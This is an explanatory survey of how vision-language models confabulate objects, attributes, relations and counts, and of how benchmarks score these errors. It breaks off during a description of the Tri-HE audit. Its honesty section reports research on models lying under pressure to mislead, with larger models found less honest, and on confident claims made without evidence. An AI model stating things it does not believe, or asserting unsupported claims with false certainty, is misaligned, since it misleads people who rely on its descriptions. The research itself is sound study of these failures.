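# Relational and attribute confabulation in vision-language models as a problem of honesty about what is seen

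## The four kinds of error and what honesty about an image requires

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about what a camera has recorded. A typical answer mixes true and false statements. For example, a model might correctly name a dog and a table, then give the dog the wrong colour or put it on the wrong side of the table, in the same assured tone. A confabulation is a confident statement about an image that the image does not support.

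Most papers call these errors hallucinations. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to psychology, where it means a percept-like experience that arises without an external stimulus, is as vivid as real perception, and is outside voluntary control. The word fits models awkwardly, because a model describing a photograph does have a stimulus and nobody has shown that it has experiences. Some writers therefore prefer "confabulation", the neurologists' word for false accounts that patients give in good faith to fill a gap in memory. That word describes a fault in the statement and leaves open whether anything went wrong earlier, in perception. Chen and colleagues keep "hallucination", define it as any inconsistency between the output and either the input or established world knowledge, and regard this definition as compatible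 with the psychological sense.

### From pixels to words

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes the common design, which has three parts. An image encoder compresses the picture into lists of numbers called features. A connector converts the features into tokens, the units in which a language model takes in text, and these join the tokens of the user's question. The language model then writes the answer. In Qwen-VL, an open model from 2023, the language model has 7.7 billion parameters, about 80% of the total, compared with 1.9 billion for the encoder and 0.08 billion for the connector. Most of that system had learned from text before it received any image features. Not all models follow this design. Fuyu-8B, for example, has no separate encoder and feeds image patches almost directly into the language model.

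The language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | image, question, tokens written so far)

This expression does not require the next word's probability to depend on the image. After "the banana is", "yellow" is probable from the words alone, and a model that didn't use the image would still be right about most bananas. Training on captions does little to discourage this, because it rewards the model for giving each word of the caption a high probability, whether that probability comes from the image or from the preceding words.

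A model's prior knowledge, meaning what it expects from training before it uses the image, can enter at several points. The encoder and the connector both discard detail, which leaves gaps for the language model to fill. Words the model has already written change the probability of later ones, so "dining table" makes "chairs" more likely. The training examples can also contain details that the images don't support. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models* that a language model that could not see the images wrote the training conversations for LLaVA, an early open model. They also note that such data rarely include questions whose right answer is "no", or examples of refusing to answer. They connect this with yes-bias, a tendency to answer yes whatever the image shows.

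*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives direct evidence that familiar combinations of objects influence what models invent. It examines the objects that four early models invented in photographs from MSCOCO, a large collection with labels for 80 kinds of object. When a dining table was in the picture, 56% to 66% of the invented objects were among the ten that most often accompany dining tables in that collection.

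### Four false sentences about one kitchen

Suppose a photograph shows a brown dog asleep under a wooden table, with three red cups on the table and nothing else in view. A model could go wrong about it in four ways:

- **Object error**, naming a thing that is not in the image: "There is a bowl next to the cups."
- **Attribute error**, giving a present object a wrong property, such as colour, material or state: "The cups are blue."
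- **Relation error**, stating a wrong position or interaction between objects that are present: "The dog is lying on the table."
- **Counting error**, stating a wrong number of objects or parts: "There are four cups."

Only the first sentence names something that isn't in the image, so a checker that compares nouns with a list of the objects present will pass the other three.

The borders are less firm than the list suggests. "The dog is awake" describes a state, while "the dog is licking a cup" describes an interaction, and verbs can fall on either side. Bai and colleagues decline to give verbs a class of their own for this reason. Counting moves around even more. The same survey files it under attributes. Tong, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Epistemic Humility in Multimodal Large Language Models*, present HumbleBench, a multiple-choice test, and the prompt that generated its questions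 puts counts under object category, next to existence. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, place both number and spatial position under attributes, along with calling a cat a dog. Applied to the kitchen, the four schemes come out like this:

| False sentence | Bai and colleagues | Tong and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues |
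|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There is a bowl" | Category | Category | Object level | Existence |
| "The cups are blue" | Attribute | Attribute | Attribute level | Attribute |
| "The dog is on the table" | Relation | Relation | Scene level | Attribute |
| "There are four cups" | Attribute | Category | Object level | Attribute |

Colour is the only one of the three finer errors on which everybody agrees.

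Two papers that each report an "attribute" or "object" rate may be measuring rather different things, so the only safe way to compare them is to check the questions themselves. Zhou and colleagues set a minimum of 600 attribute questions, with at least 100 for each of six groups: category, number, spatial position, size, state, and colour with other properties. A model could improve its attribute score there by counting better, even if its colour errors stayed the same. The object score in HumbleBench also combines presence and counting. Its checkers had to correct 22.29% of the machine-written labels on counting questions, which explains most of the high correction rate for the object class as a whole.

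### Two measures built for invented objects

Much of the research on remedies reports its success on two older measures, CHAIR and POPE. Both deal with object errors only.

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. A program picks out the object words in a caption, maps synonyms onto the 80 MSCOCO categories ("player" becomes "person"), and checks each against the objects that human annotators marked or mentioned. Two scores follow, and lower is better for both:

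CHAIR-i = invented objects ÷ all objects mentioned

CHAIR-s = captions with at least one invented object ÷ all captions

"Object Hallucination in Image Captioning" gives the example of a caption that describes a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, when the photograph has no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is absent, so CHAIR-i is 0.33, while CHAIR-s counts the whole caption as hallucinated.

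CHAIR-i checks only whether the objects a caption mentions are present, so it misses errors of position, number and colour. In the kitchen example, "A dog lies on a table beside four blue cups" gets all three wrong but scores 0 ÷ 3 = 0, because the dog, table and cups are all there. "A dog lies under a table with three red cups and a bowl" has only one mistake, the bowl, but gets a worse score of 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25.

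The CHAIR score is also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. When Li and colleagues asked the model mPLUG-Owl for "a short caption", 25.4% of its captions contained an invented object. Asking for "a brief description" raised the figure to 76.8%, with captions nearly three times as long. Longer captions give the model more chances to make a mistake, so a method can lower its CHAIR score just by making the captions shorter.

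That instability led Li and colleagues to build POPE, the Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation. It asks yes/no questions such as "Is there a cup in the image?", half about present objects and half about absent ones. It picks the absent objects in one of three ways. Random sampling might pick a zebra for the kitchen. Popular sampling picks the objects that are most frequent in the whole collection, and adversarial sampling picks those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image, such as a fork.

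For example, a model might answer six questions about the kitchen, three about objects that are present (dog, table and cup) and three about objects that are not (fork, chair and bowl). If it says yes to everything except the bowl, it gets four of the six right, an accuracy of 67%. Three of its five yes answers are correct (precision 60%), and it has confirmed all three present objects (recall 100%). The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), is 75%. The yes-rate is 83%, where an unbiased model would be near 50%.

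The yes-rate matters because a program that answered yes to every question without opening the image would score 50% accuracy and 66.7% F1. MultiModal-GPT, one of the first models tested, got exactly those scores on the popular and adversarial questions. LLaVA and mPLUG-Owl answered yes more than 95% of the time. InstructBLIP, the best of the five, fell from 88.7% accuracy on random questions to 74.4% on adversarial ones, which fits the earlier finding about objects that often appear together.

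Li and colleagues also offer evidence that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. Across four prompt wordings, LLaVA's F1 score on POPE had a standard deviation of 0.78 points, compared with 3.22 for CHAIR-i. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that answers yes to nearly every question will score about the same however the questions are worded.

Their paper leaves number, attributes and positions to future work, but both measures are still used. *Detecting Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via Cross-Modal Attention Drifts* (2026) uses POPE with its three sampling procedures, and *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) uses CHAIR with the 2018 formulas. A good result on either measure is evidence about whether a model invents objects, such as a bowl that isn't there. Whether that result carries over to attributes, such as the color of a cup, has to be tested separately.

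### Accuracy, grounding and honesty

A statement about an image is accurate if it matches the image, and grounded if it depends on what the image shows. Statements often have one property without the other. If a model says "the cups are red" about red cups because most cups in its training captions were red, the statement is accurate but not grounded, since the model would say the same about green cups. The test for grounding is therefore to change the image and check whether the statement changes to match.

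A model can also make claims that the image neither confirms nor refutes. If it adds that the cups contain coffee, and the camera angle hides their contents, the claim might well be true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations of objects in captions, which are incorrect or definitely absent given the image, from extrinsic ones, which are impossible to verify from it. Scoring against a list of correct labels handles intrinsic hallucinations well. A speaker who had looked carefully would hedge when making an extrinsic claim.

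Honesty adds a third element, the state of the speaker. It concerns how a statement relates to the information the model has. The same false sentence, such as the earlier "the cups are blue" about red cups, can arise from quite different states.

**The model perceives wrongly.** The encoder loses the colour, or passes on features that resemble those of blue cups, and the language model reports what it received. An answer that stays "blue" under different wordings, but changes when the user supplies a larger or sharper crop, would suggest this error. So would a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to test whether they contain a fact) that cannot recover "red".

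**The model claims without enough evidence.** The cups are tiny or in deep shadow, and the model states a colour anyway with no sign of doubt. The sign of this error is that the answer and its tone stay the same when the experimenter blurs the cups, recolours them or removes the image. Removing the image is not conclusive by itself, because a model might guess without an image but use one when it has it. Editing the image is therefore a better check on an answer given with the image present.

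**The model contradicts its own evidence.** For example, a probe decodes "red" from the activations while the model outputs "blue", or the model answers "red" to a plain question but writes "blue" in a longer description. This error is the hardest to establish, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer, and two conflicting replies may mean only that the model has no settled answer.

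The CHAIR paper was an early attempt to separate seeing from expecting. Rohrbach and colleagues trained one model to predict objects from the image features alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone, then checked which would have made the captioning model's mistake. One caption mistakenly described a plate of food with broccoli "and a fork". The image-only model predicted a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text-only model's first choice was "fork". Captioning systems that invented more objects tended to make more of the errors that the text-only model would have made. The method shows where an error plausibly came from, but not whether the captioning model also carried the information that no fork was there.

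Li and colleagues ran a small check that bears on the third case, although it was for another purpose. They compared captions with POPE answers from the same model. InstructBLIP answered yes for all 664 objects it had mentioned in its captions. MiniGPT-4 did so for 961 of 1,034, failing to confirm the other 73. Some of these may be statements against evidence the model had. Others may be noise from the change of question format, and it is impossible to tell which are which from the counts alone.

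CHAIR and POPE count all three cases simply as wrong answers, but the cases need different remedies. A sharper encoder would help with the first, and training the model to decline to answer would help with the second. Contrastive decoding, which chooses words by comparing the model's normal scores with its scores on a degraded input, makes most sense for the third, where the evidence is present but prior knowledge outweighs it.

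### Whether an unfounded claim is dishonest

Researchers disagree about how many of these cases should be called "dishonest". The strict view ties dishonesty to belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the receiver accept it as true, and explicitly distinguishes hallucinations from lies. Its test covers only text and checks what a model says about the same fact in two settings. One prompt gives the model a reason to mislead, such as a request to write a press statement for a client. The other prompts put the question neutrally three times, with two indirect questions added if the fact is a yes-or-no matter. A second language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model is counted as having no belief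 about the fact, and therefore as not lying.

The main argument for this strictness is that looser tests of honesty measure knowledge instead. In a comparison of 27 models, Ren and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). If they had counted every false statement as dishonest, the larger models would have looked more honest.

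Under the strict view, almost no error about an image counts as a lie. Misperception plainly doesn't, and neither does guessing at a colour if the model has no stable view of it. Even in the third case, a request to describe a kitchen gives the model no obvious reason to mislead anyone. MASK builds the motive into its scenarios and does not check for intent separately, so its method would need some rethinking before it could be of much use for ordinary captions.

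Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, also start from belief, but their definition has a wider reach. An honest system, for them, avoids asserting anything it does not believe:

Honest: for every statement S, if the system states S, then it believes S

Truthful: for every statement S, if the system states S, then S is true

Read literally, the first line counts the model that says "blue" with no belief about the cups as dishonest. MASK would record the same model as having no belief and leave its honesty score unchanged. Both accounts rest on belief, but they disagree on the second case, which is probably the most common one in image description, though error rates alone can't confirm that.

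Evans and colleagues doubt that belief is a practical standard, because it is unclear what beliefs to ascribe to a given system, and a rule against contradicting them could reward training that changes the belief instead of the statement. For example, a model that had also learned to answer "blue" to every neutral question would pass under that rule. Evans and colleagues propose a standard against negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. Under this standard, a claim that is more likely true than not can still fail if its wording suggests far more certainty than it deserves.

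Work on images has mostly gone in this direction. *MoHoBench* (Zhu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls hallucination and honesty "fundamentally distinct" and treats honesty as recognising the limits of one's knowledge and communicating them. It measures honesty by how often a model refuses questions that its image cannot answer. The average refusal rate over 28 models was 21.3%. That figure should be discounted somewhat because the benchmark kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer, which selects for failure. The largest of its four question groups is also subjective or philosophical, so those questions hardly test what a model sees. A high refusal rate would not show that a model is honest either, because a model that refused everything would score 100%. Tong and colleagues use the more cautious term "epistemic humility" and claim to measure only one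 visible part of it.

The argument for counting unwarranted confidence as dishonest is that somebody who says "the cups are blue" about a photograph implies that they looked and saw blue cups. A blind person relying on the description cannot tell whether it is a reading or a guess, and a guess misleads them even if the describer does not believe the cups are another colour. The argument against is that hedging is a skill. A model with no internal sign that its evidence is thin cannot report that it is thin, and calling the model dishonest mistakes a limit of ability for a lack of candour.

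The feasibility clause in the negligence standard makes much of this testable. If a model's activations distinguish a clear view of the cups from a poor one, but its sentence is equally firm in both cases, the model had grounds for doubt and left them out. If the activations do not distinguish the two, researchers should look for a remedy in the model's ability to judge its own view.

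## Question tests that score each kind of error separately

POPE's yes/no format can test more than whether an object is present if the test-writer keeps the objects in a question fixed and changes only the colour, number, verb or preposition. In the kitchen example, where the dog is asleep under the table, "Is the dog under the table?" and "Is the dog on the table?" name the same objects, so a model that recognises the dog and the table still has to work out where the dog is. "Are the cups red?" and "Are the cups blue?" test an attribute in the same way, and "Are there three cups?" and "Are there four cups?" test counting.

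### How one pair of questions works

A model can answer the two dog questions in four ways:

| "Under the table?" | "On the table?" | What the answers suggest | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | The model has the position right | 100% |
| No | Yes | The model has made a relation error | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | The model agrees with whatever it is asked | 50% |
| No | No | The model rejects whatever it is asked | 50% |

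Accuracy alone can't distinguish the last two rows from each other or from random guessing, so most of these benchmarks also report precision, recall or the share of yes answers.

A model can answer both questions correctly from prior knowledge, without looking at the dog, because dogs lie under tables more often than on them. The false version of a question therefore has to be about as plausible as the true one. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) criticise two older benchmarks for false statements such as "man riding shirt" and "grass is eating the horse", which a language model can reject without an image. Their own benchmark, *MMRel*, has about 22,500 questions, some 15,000 of them yes/no, on photographs and generated pictures. For positions and comparisons of size, they made the false version by swapping the two objects, so that a dog to the left of a cat becomes a cat to the left of a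 dog. For actions, they used GPT-3.5 to generate another verb that suits the same objects, such as baking a cake instead of eating it, and people checked the result.

*AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark of the same name, for which annotators wrote down a false value next to each true one. If a dog in the picture is lying down, the annotation might pair "lie" with "run", and a template turns each into a question. The benchmark covers 1,004 images with 4,924 questions about existence, 7,628 about attributes and 1,664 about relations. Its attributes include state, number and action. Its only relation is direct contact between two objects, so a model could pass even if it got wrong which of two touching objects was on top.

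*FIHA* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) automates the slow work of writing questions by hand. It extracts objects, attributes and relations from an image or its caption, uses them to fill in question templates, and makes false versions by substituting something that isn't in the picture. It produced more than 50,000 questions from 700 images. When people checked the answers on ordinary photographs, 98.2% of those derived from images and 96.0% of those derived from captions were right.

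FIHA also has an unusual scoring rule. If a model wrongly answers whether there is a bike, it automatically fails the questions about the bike's colour and position. This lets object errors lower the attribute and relation scores, which defeats some of the purpose of separating them, although a model that missed the bike can hardly have identified its colour. A relation question names two objects, so it may have two chances to be failed because of an object error. A model that recognised 80% of objects and made no relation errors could score only 64% on relations.

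### Yes-bias

Yes-bias lowers a score more when more of the questions have "no" as the right answer, and in AMBER that share differs by question type. All of its existence questions ask about absent objects. The published precision and recall scores imply that "no" was also right for about half of the attribute questions and about 41% of the relation questions. A program that always answered yes would therefore score 0% on existence, 50% on attributes and 59% on relations. mPLUG-Owl, an open model from 2023, scored 9.4%, 55.7% and 59.6%. These scores are close to what it would have got by always answering yes, so they are weak evidence that objects are hardest and relations easiest.

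GPT-4V, the best of the nine models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023, scored 89.6% on existence, 80.4% on attributes and 84.0% on relations. It answered yes less than 40% of the time, compared with 92.4% for mPLUG-Owl.

Wang and colleagues calculate AMBER's precision and recall for the answer "no", while most other benchmarks use "yes". A model with a strong yes-bias therefore has low recall on AMBER, but high recall and low precision on those other benchmarks.

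The clearest example of the second pattern comes from questions about actions. *Verb Mirage* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used HICO, a collection of photographs with labels for 117 verbs and 80 kinds of object. For a picture of someone holding a cup, the questions might be whether someone is holding a cup and whether someone is washing one. The false verb always names something people could do to that object. The last column below follows from the paper's other scores but is not in the paper. Those scores imply that "yes" was the right answer to about a third of the questions.

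| Model | Yes to actions that are happening (recall) | Yes answers that are right (precision) | Yes to actions that are not happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97% | 41% | 71% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97% | 45% | 60% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 96% | 47% | 54% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 94% | 58% | 34% |
| InstructBLIP | 87% | 56% | 35% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 87% | 62% | 26% |
| MiniCPM-Llama3-V2.5 | 85% | 67% | 21% |

Always answering yes would give a precision of about 34%, so LLaVA-1.5's 41% is a poor result. By contrast, MiniCPM accepted about a fifth of the false actions, less than a third as many as LLaVA-1.5, and missed only somewhat more of the real ones.

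Some of these mistakes may be errors in the labels. Wang, Liu and colleagues took their false verbs from the existing HICO annotations without adding new annotations, so a model loses a point when it correctly reports an action that the annotators didn't record. Missing labels might explain much of a 21% error rate, though they could hardly explain one of 71%.

Their study also includes multiple-choice questions, which a model can't answer by saying yes to everything. The best model, Qwen2-VL-7B, chose the right verb 71% of the time when the options named the object, as in "holding a cup". When the options gave only the verb, its score fell to 65%, and the other six models also did worse. Naming the object could help a model find the right part of the picture or help it guess, because some verbs go with cups more often than others.

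GPT-4o, a much stronger model, also showed a strong yes-bias on MMRel. When asked about positions in photographs, it answered yes to 98.1% of the true statements, but its precision was 55.1%, which means that it also answered yes to about 80% of the false ones. Each false statement is a true one with the objects swapped, so GPT-4o must have answered yes to both versions in at least three quarters of the pairs, such as "the dog is to the left of the cat" and "the cat is to the left of the dog".

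It is hard to call this a considered false belief about where the dog is, and MASK would record the model as having no belief about it. Of the three cases set out earlier, it looks most like a claim made without enough evidence, although a model might also detect the positions well enough and still tend to agree with the person asking.

### What makes a false relation believable

Li and colleagues traced many invented objects to familiar combinations, such as tables and chairs. In *Evaluating and Analyzing Relationship Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), Wu, Ji and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in relations. They built R-Bench, which has 11,651 yes/no questions on 4,034 images. A language model, Llama 2, drafted nearly 25,000 questions from captions, and the researchers spent about two weeks discarding those that were badly worded, wrongly labelled or not about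 relations.

Using LLaVA-1.5 as their example, they describe three kinds of co-occurrence that can mislead a model:

- **One relation suggests another.** Shown a person who was holding a hair dryer but not using it, LLaVA-1.5 answered that the person was drying her hair.
- **The subject suggests the relation.** One picture showed a cat in a football kit with a ball. Asked whether a soccer player was kicking the ball, the model said yes. Asked whether a cat was kicking it, the model correctly said no.
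- **The object suggests the relation.** The model had trouble telling someone walking a bike from someone riding it, but no trouble telling a bike from a motorbike.

The evidence for these consists of single examples and bar charts for a few cases, such as the false relations the model accepts when a man is swinging a bat. The charts show more errors for relations that often occur together in captions. They support the general idea but don't show how much of the total error each kind explains.

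Wu and colleagues blame the training captions. The average MSCOCO caption has 3.6 object words and 1.3 relation words, and 97,522 captions have no relation word, compared with 419 with no object word. Models therefore get much less training in connecting verbs and prepositions to pictures. The results for rare verbs in *Verb Mirage* fit this account. Five verbs (hold, ride, sit on, straddle and carry) make up half of the verb labels in HICO, and Wang, Liu and colleagues found that models tend to accept common verbs when the action isn't happening and reject rare ones when it is.

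If models learn from similar captions, they should make similar mistakes. Wang, Liu and colleagues combined the answers of MiniCPM, Qwen-VL-Chat and InstructBLIP, which would help if their errors were unrelated. The combination scored 75.6% on questions that named the object, less than the 80.9% that MiniCPM scored alone. Taking the majority answer from several models of this kind gives little protection against a false "yes".

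R-Bench also has 3,768 instance-level questions. For each one, the researchers mark two objects in the picture, either by drawing a red box around one and a green box around the other or by colouring the objects in, and ask whether the stated relation holds between them. The other 7,883 questions are image-level and ask only whether the relation occurs somewhere in the picture. On the same set of images, LLaVA-1.5 scored 71.3% on image-level questions but only 53.2% on the boxed ones, and it said yes to 92% of the boxed questions. The other three models scored between 52% and 59%, not far above chance.

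Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to judge relations locally, because the models could usually name a boxed object when asked (71% to 76% of the time in their check). But a model can't judge a relation without knowing which objects the question is about, and at 71% accuracy it would identify both correctly only about half the time if its errors were independent. The true accuracy is probably higher, since the check counted some correct synonyms as wrong, but the boxes may still account for a good part of the drop.

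### Positions, actions and comparisons

Relations are a mixed category, and scores vary a great deal within it. These are accuracies on the photographs in MMRel, where guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Positions | Actions | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 50.6% | 65.1% | 56.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 50.5% | 67.7% | 61.7% |
| MiniCPM-V | 52.9% | 76.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-VL | 54.1% | 69.9% | 72.2% |
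| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 79.7% | 94.8% |

The four open models were barely better than chance at judging positions, and even GPT-4o was only nine points above it. Nie and colleagues suggest that training captions tend to use vague terms such as "near" and "next to", so models learn little about left and right. They also hand-picked 710 questions about unusual relations from all the image sources. LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.4% on those, but it had scored about the same on ordinary positions, so the result shows little about the effect of unusual content.

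*Reefknot* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) similarly distinguishes "perceptive" relations, such as on, in and behind, from "cognitive" ones, such as eating and watching. The benchmark has 21,880 yes/no, multiple-choice and open-answer questions on 11,084 images. On multiple choice, GPT-4o got 40.9% of the perceptive questions wrong and 11.5% of the cognitive ones. On yes/no questions the gap was much smaller, 32.6% compared with 26.3%.

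The large gap on multiple choice arises partly because Zheng and colleagues chose the three wrong options at random. If the question is about a boy and some food, a model can probably pick "eating" from random alternatives without using the image. A cup could be on, in or behind many things, so its position is harder to guess. The gap may therefore reflect how easy the relations are to guess as much as how easy they are to see. MMRel reduces this problem for actions by using false verbs that suit the objects, and models still did worse on positions. Both benchmarks take their photographs from Visual Genome, so their results are not fully independent.

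### Whether relations are the hardest

Several of these papers conclude that relations are harder for models than objects or attributes. Wang and colleagues say this about AMBER, but their table gives it limited support. Of the nine models, four had their lowest F1 score on relations, four on attributes, and one on existence. GPT-4V did slightly better on relations than on attributes.

The existence scores in that table also look better than they should, because the right answer to every existence question is "no". Every "no" is therefore correct, and precision is automatically 100%. LLaVA-1.5 answered 71.5% of the existence questions correctly, which gives an F1 score of 83.3%. Its accuracy was nearly the same on attributes (72.0%) and relations (73.9%).

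R-Bench makes a fairer comparison because, unlike most of the others, it uses the same images and answer format for objects and relations. For every question about a relation, Wu and colleagues built two about objects, using the POPE method. All four models were worse at relations, by three to nine points. The comparison isn't perfect, because POPE picks some of its absent objects at random, and a random object is easier to reject than a false relation that a language model has written to suit the picture.

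Newer models and newer tests give a different order of difficulty again. Tong and colleagues, whose multiple-choice test adds a "none of the above" option, report scores by question type for 27 models. Object questions were the hardest for 25 of them, and attribute questions were the easiest for 26. GPT-5 scored 66.6% on objects, 72.3% on relations and 78.3% on attributes, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 71.4%, 72.2% and 78.3%. The object questions also include counting, so the low object scores don't mean that these models have trouble telling whether an object is present.

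Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark*, score counting separately. They ask models about sets of two to ten images, for example how many cars there are in total or which picture has a red cup. GPT-5 scored 78.4% on existence, 67.1% on position, 57.8% on attributes and 49.1% on counting. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell in the same order, although its attribute and counting scores were almost equal. Counting is harder here than it would be for a single image because mistakes from every picture add up in the total. The question types also use different image collections, so the gaps between their scores don't come only from the kind of error.

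In *CDH-Bench*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on pairs of pictures, one ordinary and one that breaks an expectation. On the ordinary pictures, all eight models scored lowest on attributes when the questions were yes/no. With multiple-choice questions about the same pictures, six of the eight scored lowest on counting. Relations were usually the easiest in both formats. In the ordinary pictures the expected answer is the right one, so a model that only knew what cats and mice normally do to each other would get many of the relation questions right.

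The table puts one strong model from each benchmark side by side. The numbers are accuracies, and only comparisons within a row mean anything.

| Benchmark and model | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER, GPT-4V | 89.6% | 80.4% | 84.0% | under attributes |
| FIHA, GPT-4V | 90.8% | 83.6% | 66.2% | under attributes |
| R-Bench, Qwen-VL | 86.6% | not tested | 79.2% | not tested |
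| HumbleBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 74.0% | 81.2% | 76.2% | under objects |
| Min and colleagues, GPT-5 | 78.4% | 57.8% | 67.1% | 49.1% |
| CDH-Bench, yes/no, GPT-5.4 | not tested | 86.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| CDH-Bench, multiple choice, GPT-5.4 | not tested | 97.0% | 97.0% | 90.0% |

Relations are the worst category in only two of the seven rows. One of those is FIHA, whose scoring rule can mark a relation question wrong because of an object error. Even within FIHA, three of the seven models did worst on attributes for captions of ordinary photographs. On street scenes with artificial fog, GPT-4V scored 11.1% on attributes and 20.4% on relations.

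How hard counting is compared with other attributes depends heavily on the question. In AMBER, GPT-4V scored higher on number (88.4%) than on state (76.5%), but the model only had to confirm or reject a number given in the question, which is much easier than producing a total.

Faulty benchmark questions can also make relations rank lower. *VLM-UQBench* (2026) includes 600 questions about computer-generated scenes of simple solid shapes, with 150 each on relations, attributes, existence and counting. Checking these questions against complete records of the scenes revealed problems with 94 of the relation questions. In 70 of them the description fitted more than one object, and the other 24 had more than one correct answer. The check also found faults in 23 attribute questions and 21 existence questions, but in no counting questions. Without it, a model could often have lost the point for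 a sensible answer to a relation question.

Questions about relations are easy to get wrong, because "the cup behind the plate" may describe two cups, and "behind" may depend on the point of view. Tong and colleagues had to delete 50% of their draft relation questions and 41% of their object questions. Leaving flawed questions in a benchmark will make relations look harder than they are, though deleting every difficult case may make them look too easy.

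There is reasonable evidence that the open models of 2023 and 2024 were worse at judging relations than at judging whether objects were present, but the general claim that relations are hardest doesn't hold up. There is also reasonable evidence that models of that period were particularly bad at telling left from right.

### What a forced answer leaves out

A question test measures whether a model recognises an attribute or relation that the question has already named. This format is useful because the answer is short, a program can score it, and every model is asked about the same colour, verb or preposition. It also resembles how people use these systems when they ask whether a door is open or a light is red.

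The score can change considerably when the model has to answer in its own words. On the cognitive relations in Reefknot, GPT-4o got 11.5% wrong on multiple choice and 48.8% wrong on open questions. The gap between perceptive and cognitive errors also changed. On open questions, six of the twelve models tested, including GPT-4o, made more cognitive errors than perceptive ones, although Zheng and colleagues describe perceptive errors as consistently more common.

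Part of that increase comes from the marking. A separate language model checks whether the open answer and the label mean the same thing, and it can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. The marking problem is more serious in MMRel, where GPT-4o marks open answers out of ten. Three older models averaged about 1.3 for positions in photographs and 5.3 for actions. These scores agree with the models' yes/no results, but GPT-4o itself had scored only 59% on positions.

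These benchmarks also force an answer, so the model cannot express doubt. Like POPE, they count a misreading, a guess and mere agreement as the same mistake.

A wrong answer also doesn't mean that the model would have made the claim unprompted. In the example of the cat in the football kit, the soccer player came from the question. AMBER allows a rough comparison for objects, because Wang and colleagues also asked each model to describe the images freely. LLaVA said yes to 95.6% of the questions about absent objects, but only 11.5% of the objects in its own descriptions were invented. The two percentages have different denominators, and Wang and colleagues deliberately chose questions about things that a model is likely to imagine. Even so, LLaVA plainly said yes to many objects that it would not have mentioned itself. Wang and colleagues could not make the same comparison for attributes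 and relations, because a free description might not mention them.

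## Checking what models say in free descriptions

A free description shows which claims a model makes when nobody has suggested an answer. It is harder to score than a yes/no answer, because the scorer first has to work out what the model has claimed. Most methods split the text into small claims, check each one against the image or a record of its contents, and calculate the rate of each kind of error.

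### Scoring one caption

Suppose a model describes the kitchen photograph, with its brown dog asleep under a wooden table and three red cups on top, in three sentences: "A black dog is asleep under a wooden table. Four red cups stand on the table. A bowl sits beside the cups." These contain twelve atomic claims, meaning claims small enough to be simply true or false:

| Kind of claim | Claims | False | Error rate |
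|---|---|---|---|
| Object | dog, table, cups, bowl | bowl | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Attribute | black dog, sleeping dog, wooden table, red cups | black dog | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Relation | dog under table, cups on table, bowl beside cups | bowl beside cups | 1 of 3 (33%) |
| Counting | four cups | four cups | 1 of 1 (100%) |

Four of the twelve claims (33%) are false. One of the four is a relation error that occurs only because the description includes a bowl that isn't in the image. Excluding relations that involve missing objects would leave no relation errors and lower the overall rate to 3 in 11 (27%). Counting faulty sentences instead of claims would give 100%, because every sentence contains a mistake.

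According to *DetailVerifyBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), FaithScore checks atomic claims one by one in this way. HalLoc marks the individual wrong words in about 156,000 short texts with planted errors.

Another approach turns the text into triplets of the form (object, relation, object). The kitchen caption becomes (black dog, asleep under, wooden table), (four red cups, stand on, table) and (bowl, beside, cups). This format has no separate place for colours and numbers, so they become part of the object. A strict judge would find an object error in all three triplets, while a judge that ignored adjectives and numbers would find one only in the last.

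### Whether relation errors outnumber object errors

The best-known audit with triplets is Tri-HE, which Wu, Chung and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Unified Triplet-Level Hallucination Evaluation for Large Vision-Language Models*. It uses 300 photographs from GQA, a collection that comes with scene graphs, which list the objects in each picture and the relations between them. GPT-4V was told to write ten questions about each photograph with answers that have to be inferred, such as what season it might be from the way people are dressed. Three people removed the faulty questions, leaving 1,226. These are open questions, not requests for a description.

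GPT-4 extracts the triplets from each answer. A second prompt then gives GPT-4 the scene graph, without the image, and asks whether each triplet appears in the graph or follows from it. If not, GPT-4 names the part that lacks support, which can be either object or the relation. The score for one question is:

error rate = unsupported triplets ÷ all triplets in the answer

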